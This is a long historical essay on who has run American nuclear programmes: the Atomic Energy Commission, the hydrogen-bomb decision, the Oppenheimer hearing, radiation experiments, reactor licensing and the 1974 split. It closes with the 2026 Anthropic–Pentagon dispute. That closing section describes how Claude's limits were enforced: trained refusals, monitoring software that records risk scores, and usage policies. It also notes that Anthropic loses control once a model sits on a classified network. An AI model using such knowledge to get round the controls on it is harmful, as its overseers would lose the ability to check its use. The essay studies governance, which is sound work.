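Several senators thought David Lilienthal, Truman's choice to chair the Commission, was too left-wing for the job. He was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Kenneth McKellar, a senator from Tennessee, had quarrelled with him there for years and now accused him of Communist sympathies. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, records that McKellar was still writing to other senators in late February 1947. The Senate confirmed Lilienthal by 50 votes to 31 on 9 April, when he had already been in charge for three months.

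Whether someone like Lilienthal or a general ran the programme mattered less for weapons production than either side in that fight had expected. Both had assumed it would matter a great deal.

### Weapons came first

The 1946 Act made the "common defense and security" the Commission's paramount objective. The commissioners warned Truman that the country had too few bombs, and they set about making more. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), a history written inside the Department of Energy, describes how the Commission converted an obsolete Oak Ridge plant to make weapon parts, solved operating problems in the Hanford reactors and decided to build two more. In the spring of 1948 it tested bombs at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll, and the results allowed it to double the stockpile.

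The armed forces then asked for more. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided they needed far more bombs than the Commission's plants could produce. During the Korean War, Truman approved an expansion costing $1.4 billion, as much as all the Manhattan Project's plants had cost, and in January 1952 the National Security Council approved another for $4.9 billion. Once the new plants were running, the Commission regularly exceeded its production goals.

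The commissioners sometimes resisted, as when Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist, wanted a second weapons laboratory and at first failed to persuade them. He took his case to the Joint Committee and the Defense Department, and by March 1952 he had so many allies that the Commission gave way and built the laboratory at Livermore, California. A year later, the Commission signed an agreement with the Defense Department to develop and produce weapons to military specifications.

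By 1950 the stockpile had grown from 13 weapons to 299, according to the Department of Energy (1993). The online table *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* lists 18,638 for 1960. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the peak at 31,255, at the end of fiscal year 1967. The commissioners did not choose these numbers, but there is little sign that civilian management slowed the growth.

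### The advisers' report on the Super

The Commission's most serious disagreement with the military was over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others urged the government to respond by building a much more powerful weapon, called the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can always add more of it, so the size of the explosion has no natural upper limit.

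The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider whether the Commission was doing enough for national security. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and eight of the nine members attended; Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They consulted the commissioners, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other officers. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb.

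Some of the reasons were technical. The only way to learn whether a design worked was to build and explode one, and that might take many tests. The weapon would also need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium and has to be made in reactors. Even so, the advisers thought that an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

They objected mainly that the weapon could not be aimed only at military targets, because they expected it to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs and to damage hundreds of square miles. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, thought the United States should give it up unconditionally because it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used the new weapon.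 Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

The committee was proposing to forgo one new type of bomb and rely on a growing arsenal of ordinary atomic bombs, not to disarm. In the same report, it said that the production of fissionable material might be too low and asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

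### Three commissioners against two

The commissioners normally decided for themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. But they sent the question of the hydrogen bomb to the president, because they thought the consequences went too far beyond their own responsibilities. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum Truman received in November, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss disagreed.

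All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises. They agreed that the hydrogen bomb would take at least three years to build, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a similar time, and that by 1956 it might not greatly increase the area American forces could destroy. They also accepted that it might leave the United States worse off, since an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship to an American port.

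Lilienthal argued that Americans already put too much faith in atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems, and that the hydrogen bomb would encourage this. Smyth thought a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Dean replied that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He also thought the prospect of a single weapon that could obliterate Moscow might deter a war.

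Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control before starting development. They would proceed only if this failed and the Defense Department agreed. Strauss soon hardened his position, and later in November he wrote separately to Truman to urge development at the highest priority.

The three commissioners in the majority referred the question to Truman when they might have decided it themselves. If they had treated the Super like any other weapon, their votes would have been enough to refuse it, at least until Truman or Congress intervened. That would probably have happened soon, because the Joint Committee was already campaigning for the bomb.

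### Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal

Truman passed the matter to a three-member special committee of the National Security Council: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. They met as a group only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal argued so badly at their first meeting in December.

By then, according to the encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs had told Johnson that the scientific advisers had exceeded their jurisdiction by suggesting strategic policy, and that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to build the weapon. They had a point about jurisdiction, since the 1946 Act confined the General Advisory Committee to scientific and technical matters. But the Commission had asked the advisers a broad question about national security, and the Chiefs' own case rested on guesses about Soviet intentions that were no more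 technical than the advisers' fears. In January Johnson sent one of the Chiefs' papers straight to Truman without waiting for Acheson and Lilienthal.

History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that he was "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", and adds that he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. He had apparently first heard of the hydrogen bomb only in early October.

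On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman at the White House for about seven minutes and recommended that the Commission find out whether the weapon was feasible. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but began to explain his reservations, and Truman cut him off. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When told that they could, he said the United States had no choice.

In a letter to Lilienthal that day (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023), Truman left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department jointly, which gave the military an equal say in how fast a civilian agency worked. He also ordered officials to release no further information about the project without his approval.

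### How few people decided

Sixteen people had a formal role in advising or deciding: eight scientists, five commissioners, two cabinet secretaries and the president. The Joint Chiefs and the members of the Joint Committee pressured them, and a few scientists and staff knew about the dispute. The rest of Congress had no vote.

The public learned of the hydrogen bomb work mostly by accident. In November 1949 Edwin Johnson, the senator who had sponsored the Army's bill in 1945, let slip on television that scientists were trying to build a far more powerful bomb. Newspapers followed up, but no official explained the decision before Truman made it. His announcement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, said he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. It did not make clear that he had overruled most of the commissioners and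 all the advisers who attended.

The civilians had wanted more openness. The General Advisory Committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and all five commissioners told Truman that public discussion was both desirable and inevitable. They thought discussion would reveal no secrets because the general principle was already so well known. The committee's report remained secret until 1974.

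Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, then showed that the proposed hydrogen bomb design would not ignite, and he and Teller did not find one that would until the spring of 1951. In November 1952 the Commission tested an experimental device that exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, more than 500 times that of the first atomic test. The Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage design in 1955. The advisers had been too hopeful in thinking it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade.

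That does not settle whether their advice was bad. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it was basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up quickly, protected in the meantime by its atomic bombs. York had built hydrogen bombs himself, which makes him a more persuasive witness than most critics of the decision. But he knew how small the Soviet arsenal of the early 1950s had been, which Truman did not know when he made the decision.

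### The case against Oppenheimer

Four years later the Commission brought charges against Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee that gave this advice. Strauss was now the Commission's chairman, and Kenneth Nichols, the general who had argued for military custody in 1948, was its general manager. After William Borden's accusation reached the White House, Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Nichols sent Oppenheimer the list of charges in December 1953.

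Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his friendships with Communists before and during the war, and his false statements to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, and had continued to do so after Truman decided to develop it.

A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard the case in April and May 1954. The hearing was supposed to be an inquiry, but it worked like a trial in which one side had most of the evidence:

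- The board read the FBI's files with Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, before the hearing began.
- Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the secret documents that Robb used to question witnesses.
- The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported on them to Strauss.

In the testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb questioned Oppenheimer closely about the 1949 report and asked whether the statement he had signed opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program."

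The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced its own decision on 29 June, the day before his clearance was due to expire. Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell voted to deny him access to Restricted Data, and Smyth voted to reinstate his clearance.

The majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not punishing his opinion of the bomb. This is hard to accept at face value, because the Commission, with Strauss among its members, had reviewed most of the same material in 1947 and cleared him. The main change since then was that he had given unwelcome advice and made powerful enemies, although the political climate had also become harsher. One of the charges he had to answer concerned advice that the government had asked him to give.

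The Commission gave Oppenheimer its Enrico Fermi Award in 1963 but left its 1954 decision on his security clearance in place. Its successor, the Department of Energy, annulled the decision on 16 December 2022, 55 years after his death. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, called the decision the result of "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations".

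The Army had treated Oppenheimer better during the war. In 1943 Groves ordered his clearance over the objections of security officers, because he thought the project could not do without him. Groves testified in 1954 that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the standard of the 1946 Act. Even so, the country's best-known scientific adviser lost his access under civilian management.

### Experiments on patients

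The Commission also inherited secret medical research from the Manhattan Project, whose doctors had begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium in 1945 to see how the body retained and excreted it. The doctors wanted to protect workers who handled the metal, and nobody expected the injections to help the patients.

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and similar research. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the committee's report, describes what the new civilian officials did when they learned of the injections. A wartime medical officer had recommended releasing a paper on two of the patients. On 28 February 1947 a Commission declassification officer refused, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. Scientists at the Argonne laboratory thought publication would not harm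 the national interest, but the Commission still withheld the paper. Los Alamos and Rochester researchers prepared a fuller report on the injections in 1950, but it was not available to the public until 1971.

At the same time, the Commission adopted rules that were strict for the period. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that such research on patients should offer some prospect of treatment and that two doctors should certify that the patient understood and agreed. In November he called for "informed consent in writing". None of the 17 injections before his letters met these conditions. The Commission then used the rules to decide which old experiments it could safely reveal, which gave it a reason to keep the earlier abuses secret.

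The Commission's rules hardly circulated, even among its own researchers. The Defense Department adopted a policy on human experiments in 1953 and also kept it secret. The civilians had adopted their rules six years before the military did, but nobody had told patients about their rights, so they could not insist on them.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) counts nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments sponsored by several federal agencies between 1944 and 1974. Most gave people small amounts of radioactive material as tracers to follow a process in the body, and probably caused no physical harm. But some raised children's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would accept today, and in several others patients died soon after receiving large doses. The records were usually too fragmentary to identify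 the subjects or show how much radiation they had received.

### Fallout

The government also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times, usually in secret, to test weapons and equipment and to study how radioactive material spreads. Where investigators could reconstruct the doses, they thought the releases were unlikely to have directly harmed the public. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion, was separate from these releases and reached far more people.

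In March 1954 fallout from a hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands. Ten days later the Commission announced that the evacuated islanders had no burns and were well, but many soon developed radiation burns. In the same period, researchers for the Commission collected human tissue to measure how much fallout people had absorbed. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, the researchers used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. The committee found clear evidence that officials were worried about public relations but had difficulty finding a national security reason for the secrecy. The Commission also denied sponsoring experiments on people, although one of its own divisions was advertising the results.

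Uranium miners suffered the worst physical harm in the committee's summary. At least several hundred of the men who dug ore for the weapons programme died of lung cancer caused by radon, a radioactive gas that builds up underground. Government researchers were studying the miners at the time. Ventilating the mines would have reduced the danger, but the government did not require it and did not adequately warn the men.

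AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that secrecy had probably done more damage than radiation. That may be true of the tracer studies and the deliberate releases, but it seems implausible for the miners.

The one direct comparison with the military comes from the Nevada test site, where the Commission's civilian test manager was more cautious than the officers, but the Commission did not insist on following his advice. In 1951 the Defense Department sent about 5,000 soldiers there to train for atomic war, and the Commission was responsible for protecting them from radiation. Anders and colleagues write that the test manager thought the military had planned some experiments too hastily and advised the Commission to take complete control of future tests. The military kept control of its own experiments and eventually took over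 responsibility for the soldiers' radiation safety.

### What the Army would have done differently

If the Army had run the programme, the most obvious difference would have been who held the bombs. The services would have had them from the start, and Truman would have had no civilian agency to leave them with when Forrestal asked for the stockpile in 1948. His control over their use would have depended entirely on officers' obedience. Presidents gave up most of the advantage of civilian custody within about a decade, but they had it while the rules on use were least settled.

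Under military control, the president would probably have received less independent advice too. The Army would certainly have consulted scientists, as it did during the war, but it would have chosen them itself and could have kept their objections from the president. In 1949 Truman received a written case against the Super from a majority of the commissioners, together with the advisers' report. The Joint Chiefs would have been very unlikely to forward a similar document about a weapon they wanted.

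Civilians like Conant might have sat on the part-time board that the Army's 1945 bill proposed. Conant, one of the Super's firmest opponents, would then have had a vote instead of an advisory role. The officers on the board might have outvoted him, or he might have persuaded some of them.

Civilian control increased research freedom less than the scientists of 1945 expected. An early Atomic Energy Commission report describes more than 1,800 shipments of radioisotopes, the radioactive materials used as tracers, to nearly 300 institutions in a year. Recipients had to publish their results. But the Army had started the shipments in August 1946, before the Commission took over, and the Navy was also paying for a great deal of unclassified university physics in those years. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Commission's first research director, James Fisk, advised it to be very cautious about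 supporting basic research. Civilian management probably helped scientists, especially those who wanted to publish, but military-funded research was not always secret.

Evidence from long after the Commission's abolition suggests that civilians who run a weapons programme can be more open than its military customers. The Department of Energy proposed releasing stockpile figures in 1992 and again in 1998, and the Pentagon objected both times, according to the department's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000). Secrecy News reports that the Pentagon also blocked the release of the explosive power of retired weapons. This is weak evidence about the 1940s, however, because the Commission itself told Congress in July 1947, in the letter introducing its report (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947), that it could not discuss important parts of its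 work in public. The government did not release a full warhead count for the early years until 1993.

### What would have stayed the same

The stockpile would almost certainly have grown in much the same way under military control. The Joint Chiefs set the requirements, presidents approved them and Congress paid. The capacity of the Commission's plants was the main restraint on demand only briefly. An Army programme might have expanded earlier, since it would have had no separate agency to persuade, but it would have needed the same uranium, reactors and money.

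The hydrogen bomb would also have gone ahead under military control, since Truman approved it against the advice of most of the commissioners. Civilians in Congress pressed for the bomb, as did military officers, and the final argument for it, that the Soviet Union could build one, applied regardless of who ran Los Alamos.

The Army would have had at least as much reason to hide the plutonium injections, since it had been responsible for them. It would probably have told the public no more about fallout than the civilian commissioners did, and the miners would have been no safer. The Oppenheimer case is harder to judge. Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access to classified information, and a general managing the programme would also have had to respond to that order. But the Army might have protected him as a useful scientist, as Groves did, or might never have given him an independent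 committee from which to oppose it.

Many of the same people would have been involved under military control, including former officers such as Nichols and Strauss. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth were the commissioners who differed most clearly from the military. They did so because of their own views, and a president could replace them with people who held different ones. Lilienthal and Pike had left by the time Strauss became chairman in 1953.

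## What happened when private companies were let in?

Most of the people who made American nuclear weapons worked for contractors rather than the Army or the Commission. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) reports that in 1952 the Commission had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000. Private companies were therefore already doing much of the programme's work when Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The new Act also let them own reactors under licence from the Commission, which then had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry.

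### Companies in government plants

Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, explains that the wartime government hired firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide because it lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work itself. The Commission kept this arrangement. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium reactors, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The government owned the plants and the fissionable material, and the contractors supplied the managers, scientists and workers.

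The government also bore most of the risk. It had paid for the plants, so a contractor could lose its contract but not a factory. Congress later protected contractors against claims from the public. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents, covers companies that run government nuclear sites.

A government contract could bring a company experience as well as a fee. General Electric agreed to run Hanford for Groves in 1946, and in return the government provided a nuclear laboratory for it to operate near its offices in Schenectady, New York. Its rival Westinghouse ran another government laboratory and designed the reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*. The two companies learned the business largely at public expense, and by 1968 they had won 77 percent of the orders for the standard type of American power reactor.

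The 1946 settlement was thus less purely public than it looks on paper. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what to make and owned the result, but most of the people who knew how to make it worked for a company or a university. The Department of Energy still operates this way. Poneman, a former deputy secretary of the department, counts more than 95,000 contractor staff supervised, "at least theoretically", by about 14,000 federal officials.

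### What the 1954 Act changed

Under the 1946 monopoly, companies could not own power reactors, and secrecy kept them from learning much about how reactors worked. Congress changed this mainly for foreign policy reasons. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses.

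The 1954 Act, which The National Interest recommends as a model for AI, gave companies access to much of the technical information they had lacked. It also let them build and own reactors if they obtained a licence, which they did in two steps:

- The company sent the Commission a safety analysis of the proposed plant. The Commission's regulatory staff reviewed it, as did a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The commissioners then granted a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public.
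- After construction, the company needed an operating licence, which the Commission granted if the finished plant met its safety requirements.

A company could therefore start building before anyone had answered all the safety questions. The Commission defended this as the only way to develop a new technology quickly. But by the time the Commission decided whether a plant could operate, the owner had already spent most of the money, which must have made refusal harder.

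The government still owned the fuel. Companies could use fissionable material under licence but not buy it, because officials wanted to secure a supply for weapons. In August 1964 Congress allowed companies to own the material and required them to take over, by mid-1973, whatever they were leasing. The government kept the enrichment plants, which raise the share of the rare, fissionable form of uranium to the level a reactor needs, so American reactor owners still depended on it for an essential step in making their fuel. From 1969 it could enrich a customer's uranium for a fee.

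Few companies hurried to build nuclear plants. They would cost far more than coal plants at first, and participants at a 1957 business symposium saw little chance of quick profits in the next decade. In January 1955 the Commission offered companies help with research and seven years' free use of government fuel. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought this was too slow. In 1956 Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the Commission build six power plants itself, each of a different design. Strauss, still the Commission's chairman, replied that private industry would do the job faster, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill.

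### Who would pay for an accident?

Insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident near a city might cost much more. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless Congress dealt with the problem. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said his company would finish its plant but not load the fuel.

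Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of claims from an accident, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The reactor's owner was not liable for anything above the combined $560 million, although Congress could vote further payments. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. Clinton Anderson, the senator who sponsored the bill, chose $500 million rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check".

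The Act benefited the public because people injured in an accident could expect some compensation even if the utility went bankrupt. But Walker and Wellock judge that Congress passed it largely to promote the industry, and the companies' threats support that judgment. The unwillingness of owners and insurers to accept the risk was useful evidence that it was large, or at least poorly understood. The Act let construction go ahead without settling how large the risk was.

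Congress has since moved most of the cost to the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, every large reactor pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total coverage at more than $16 billion. Congress passed the original law to help a new industry get started, but the government can now grant this protection until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society.

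### Promoter and regulator

After the 1954 Act, the Commission still made nuclear weapons, but it also had to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". His colleagues cared about safety, partly because a bad accident could ruin the industry, but they more readily assumed that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

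In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that it did not have enough information to say that the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The Commission refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, a commissioner who voted for the permit, admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily grant one at that stage, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

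Anderson, then chairman of the Joint Committee, asked its staff whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. The staff advised against the split, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. This was a good argument in the 1950s, because few people understood reactors, most of them worked for the Commission or its contractors, and an inspector who had never helped design a reactor might not know what to look for. Anderson settled for making the advisers' reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission disliked both changes but accepted them because he had attached them to the Price-Anderson bill, which it badly wanted.

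The Commission later tried to separate promotion from safety regulation internally. In 1961 it made the director of regulation report directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved his staff to a building 18 miles from headquarters. But the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both. The director could only give advice on the Commission's own reactors, and Congress had exempted the government's weapons plants from the licensing rules that private companies had to meet.

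### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, this heat could melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to prevent that by quickly pumping in more water. For early, small reactors, engineers expected the containment building, a heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted.

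In the mid-1960s, utilities began ordering many more reactors, some of them five times as powerful as any then running. A Commission task force concluded in 1967 that melted fuel in a plant that large might break through the containment. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had fully tested under accident conditions. The Commission published the findings but left them out of its press release and removed the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to obtain.

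The Commission was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out whether emergency cooling worked, but the project fell years behind. Walker blames poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, as well as design changes, strict quality standards and tight budgets. The Commission's priorities made matters worse. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the money for safety research, and both the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted him to concentrate on the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The regulatory staff needed the results but had no control over which research Shaw funded.

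In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests. They heated a model reactor core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long instead of twelve feet, and it had one cooling loop, while a real plant had at least two. The tests therefore did not prove that real systems would fail. But the researchers had not expected this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations the Commission relied on to license real plants.

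Harold Price, the director of regulation, asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer to investigate. Hanauer soon learned that the researchers had taken the test model apart, that there was no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the twelve people doing the work were about to lose their jobs. Meanwhile the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, which it had a legal duty to keep informed. Two committee members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho, and on 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page.

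On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the Commission announced interim rules. Reactor owners had to show that, after a loss of cooling water, the metal casing of the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit and cool before it became brittle. They also had to assume that any emergency water pumped in during the initial escape of coolant would not reach the core. A few plants would have to reduce their power by 2 to 8 percent. The restrictions were real, but Walker concludes that the Commission issued them so quickly mainly for political reasons. It wanted to reassure its licensing boards and avoid delays, and President Richard Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

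The rules reassured few people. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licences, and researchers at the Commission's own Oak Ridge laboratory privately doubted that the temperature limit was low enough. In December a licensing board said it did not know enough about emergency cooling to approve a plant near New York City.

The Commission then held public hearings, which began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who wrote from the critics' side, list the participants as the regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of utilities and a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups. They point out that the hearing board consisted of Commission employees. The testimony nevertheless exposed disagreements among the Commission's own experts, and the final rule made what Walker and Wellock call small but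 important revisions to the interim one. The appeal judge Robinson recounts that the Commission refused a separate petition from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power.

The Commission was more right than its critics about the engineering, because the open questions about emergency cooling proved solvable. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a stuck valve let cooling water escape, and the emergency system started as designed. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency system's flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

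But the critics were right about the Commission's conduct. It had cut the research that might have settled the matter earlier, hidden an unwelcome result and written rules before its own experts had finished their work. A regulator that didn't also promote reactors might still have made mistakes, but it would have had less reason to do these things.

### The split of 1974

James Schlesinger, who became chairman in August 1971, tried to change the Commission's role. That October he told industry executives not to expect it "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles", and said it should act as a referee. By then many people no longer believed it could, and one critic compared its oversight of the industry to letting a fox guard a henhouse.

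The scarcity of experts had also become a weaker argument for keeping regulators and promoters in one agency. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew sevenfold, so sharing an agency had not given the regulators enough people. Walker reports that other offices in the Commission saw an advantage in keeping the regulators few and overworked. Experts were still hard to find, but the Commission had been using its own mainly for work other than regulation.

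The industry, meanwhile, complained that licensing took too long. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Critics who wanted stricter regulation and companies that wanted faster permits could therefore support the same reform, and in October 1974 Congress split the Commission in two.

The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme, the laboratories and the promotion of nuclear power. Three years later it became part of the new Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975 and took over licensing and safety rules for private reactors. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, its unresolved safety questions and much of the public's distrust. That March, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks started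 a seven-hour fire at an Alabama nuclear plant, which nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

The split also changed who ran the weapons programme. Five commissioners had run it under the old Commission, but a single administrator headed the new energy agency, and a cabinet secretary heads the Department of Energy today. The new regulator kept the five-commissioner structure. Civilians still make the country's nuclear weapons, but the kind of independent board that Congress created in 1946 to run that work now only regulates private industry.

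Separating the regulator from the promoter did not end the pressure to license reactors faster. In 2024, Congress passed a law to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and President Trump has since ordered further changes. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that these reforms are making the commission more efficient, but warn that badly chosen changes could undermine public confidence.

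## Who decides how the US military may use frontier AI?

General Electric's threat to stop work on a reactor helped it secure a favorable 1957 law on accident costs. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. One federal court has since ruled that the government acted unlawfully, while another, applying a different procurement law, ruled that it acted lawfully.

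### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top-secret projects. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026.

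Anthropic limited what its customers could do with Claude in three ways. It trained the model to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make nuclear or biological weapons. It ran software that could detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, but in the version for national security agencies, the software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. It also required customers to accept a usage policy. The policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

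Training of this kind resembles the coded locks of the 1960s because it is part of the model and works no matter who has a copy. The usage policy, by contrast, depended on the military keeping to its contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to a classified network, the military had custody of that copy, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down.

### "All lawful uses"

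In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

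Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in a statement quoted in *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. On weapons, he argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

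The capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. American forces used Claude in the 3 January operation through Palantir, a software contractor. An Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive about Claude's use, and a senior official told Axios that the question implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

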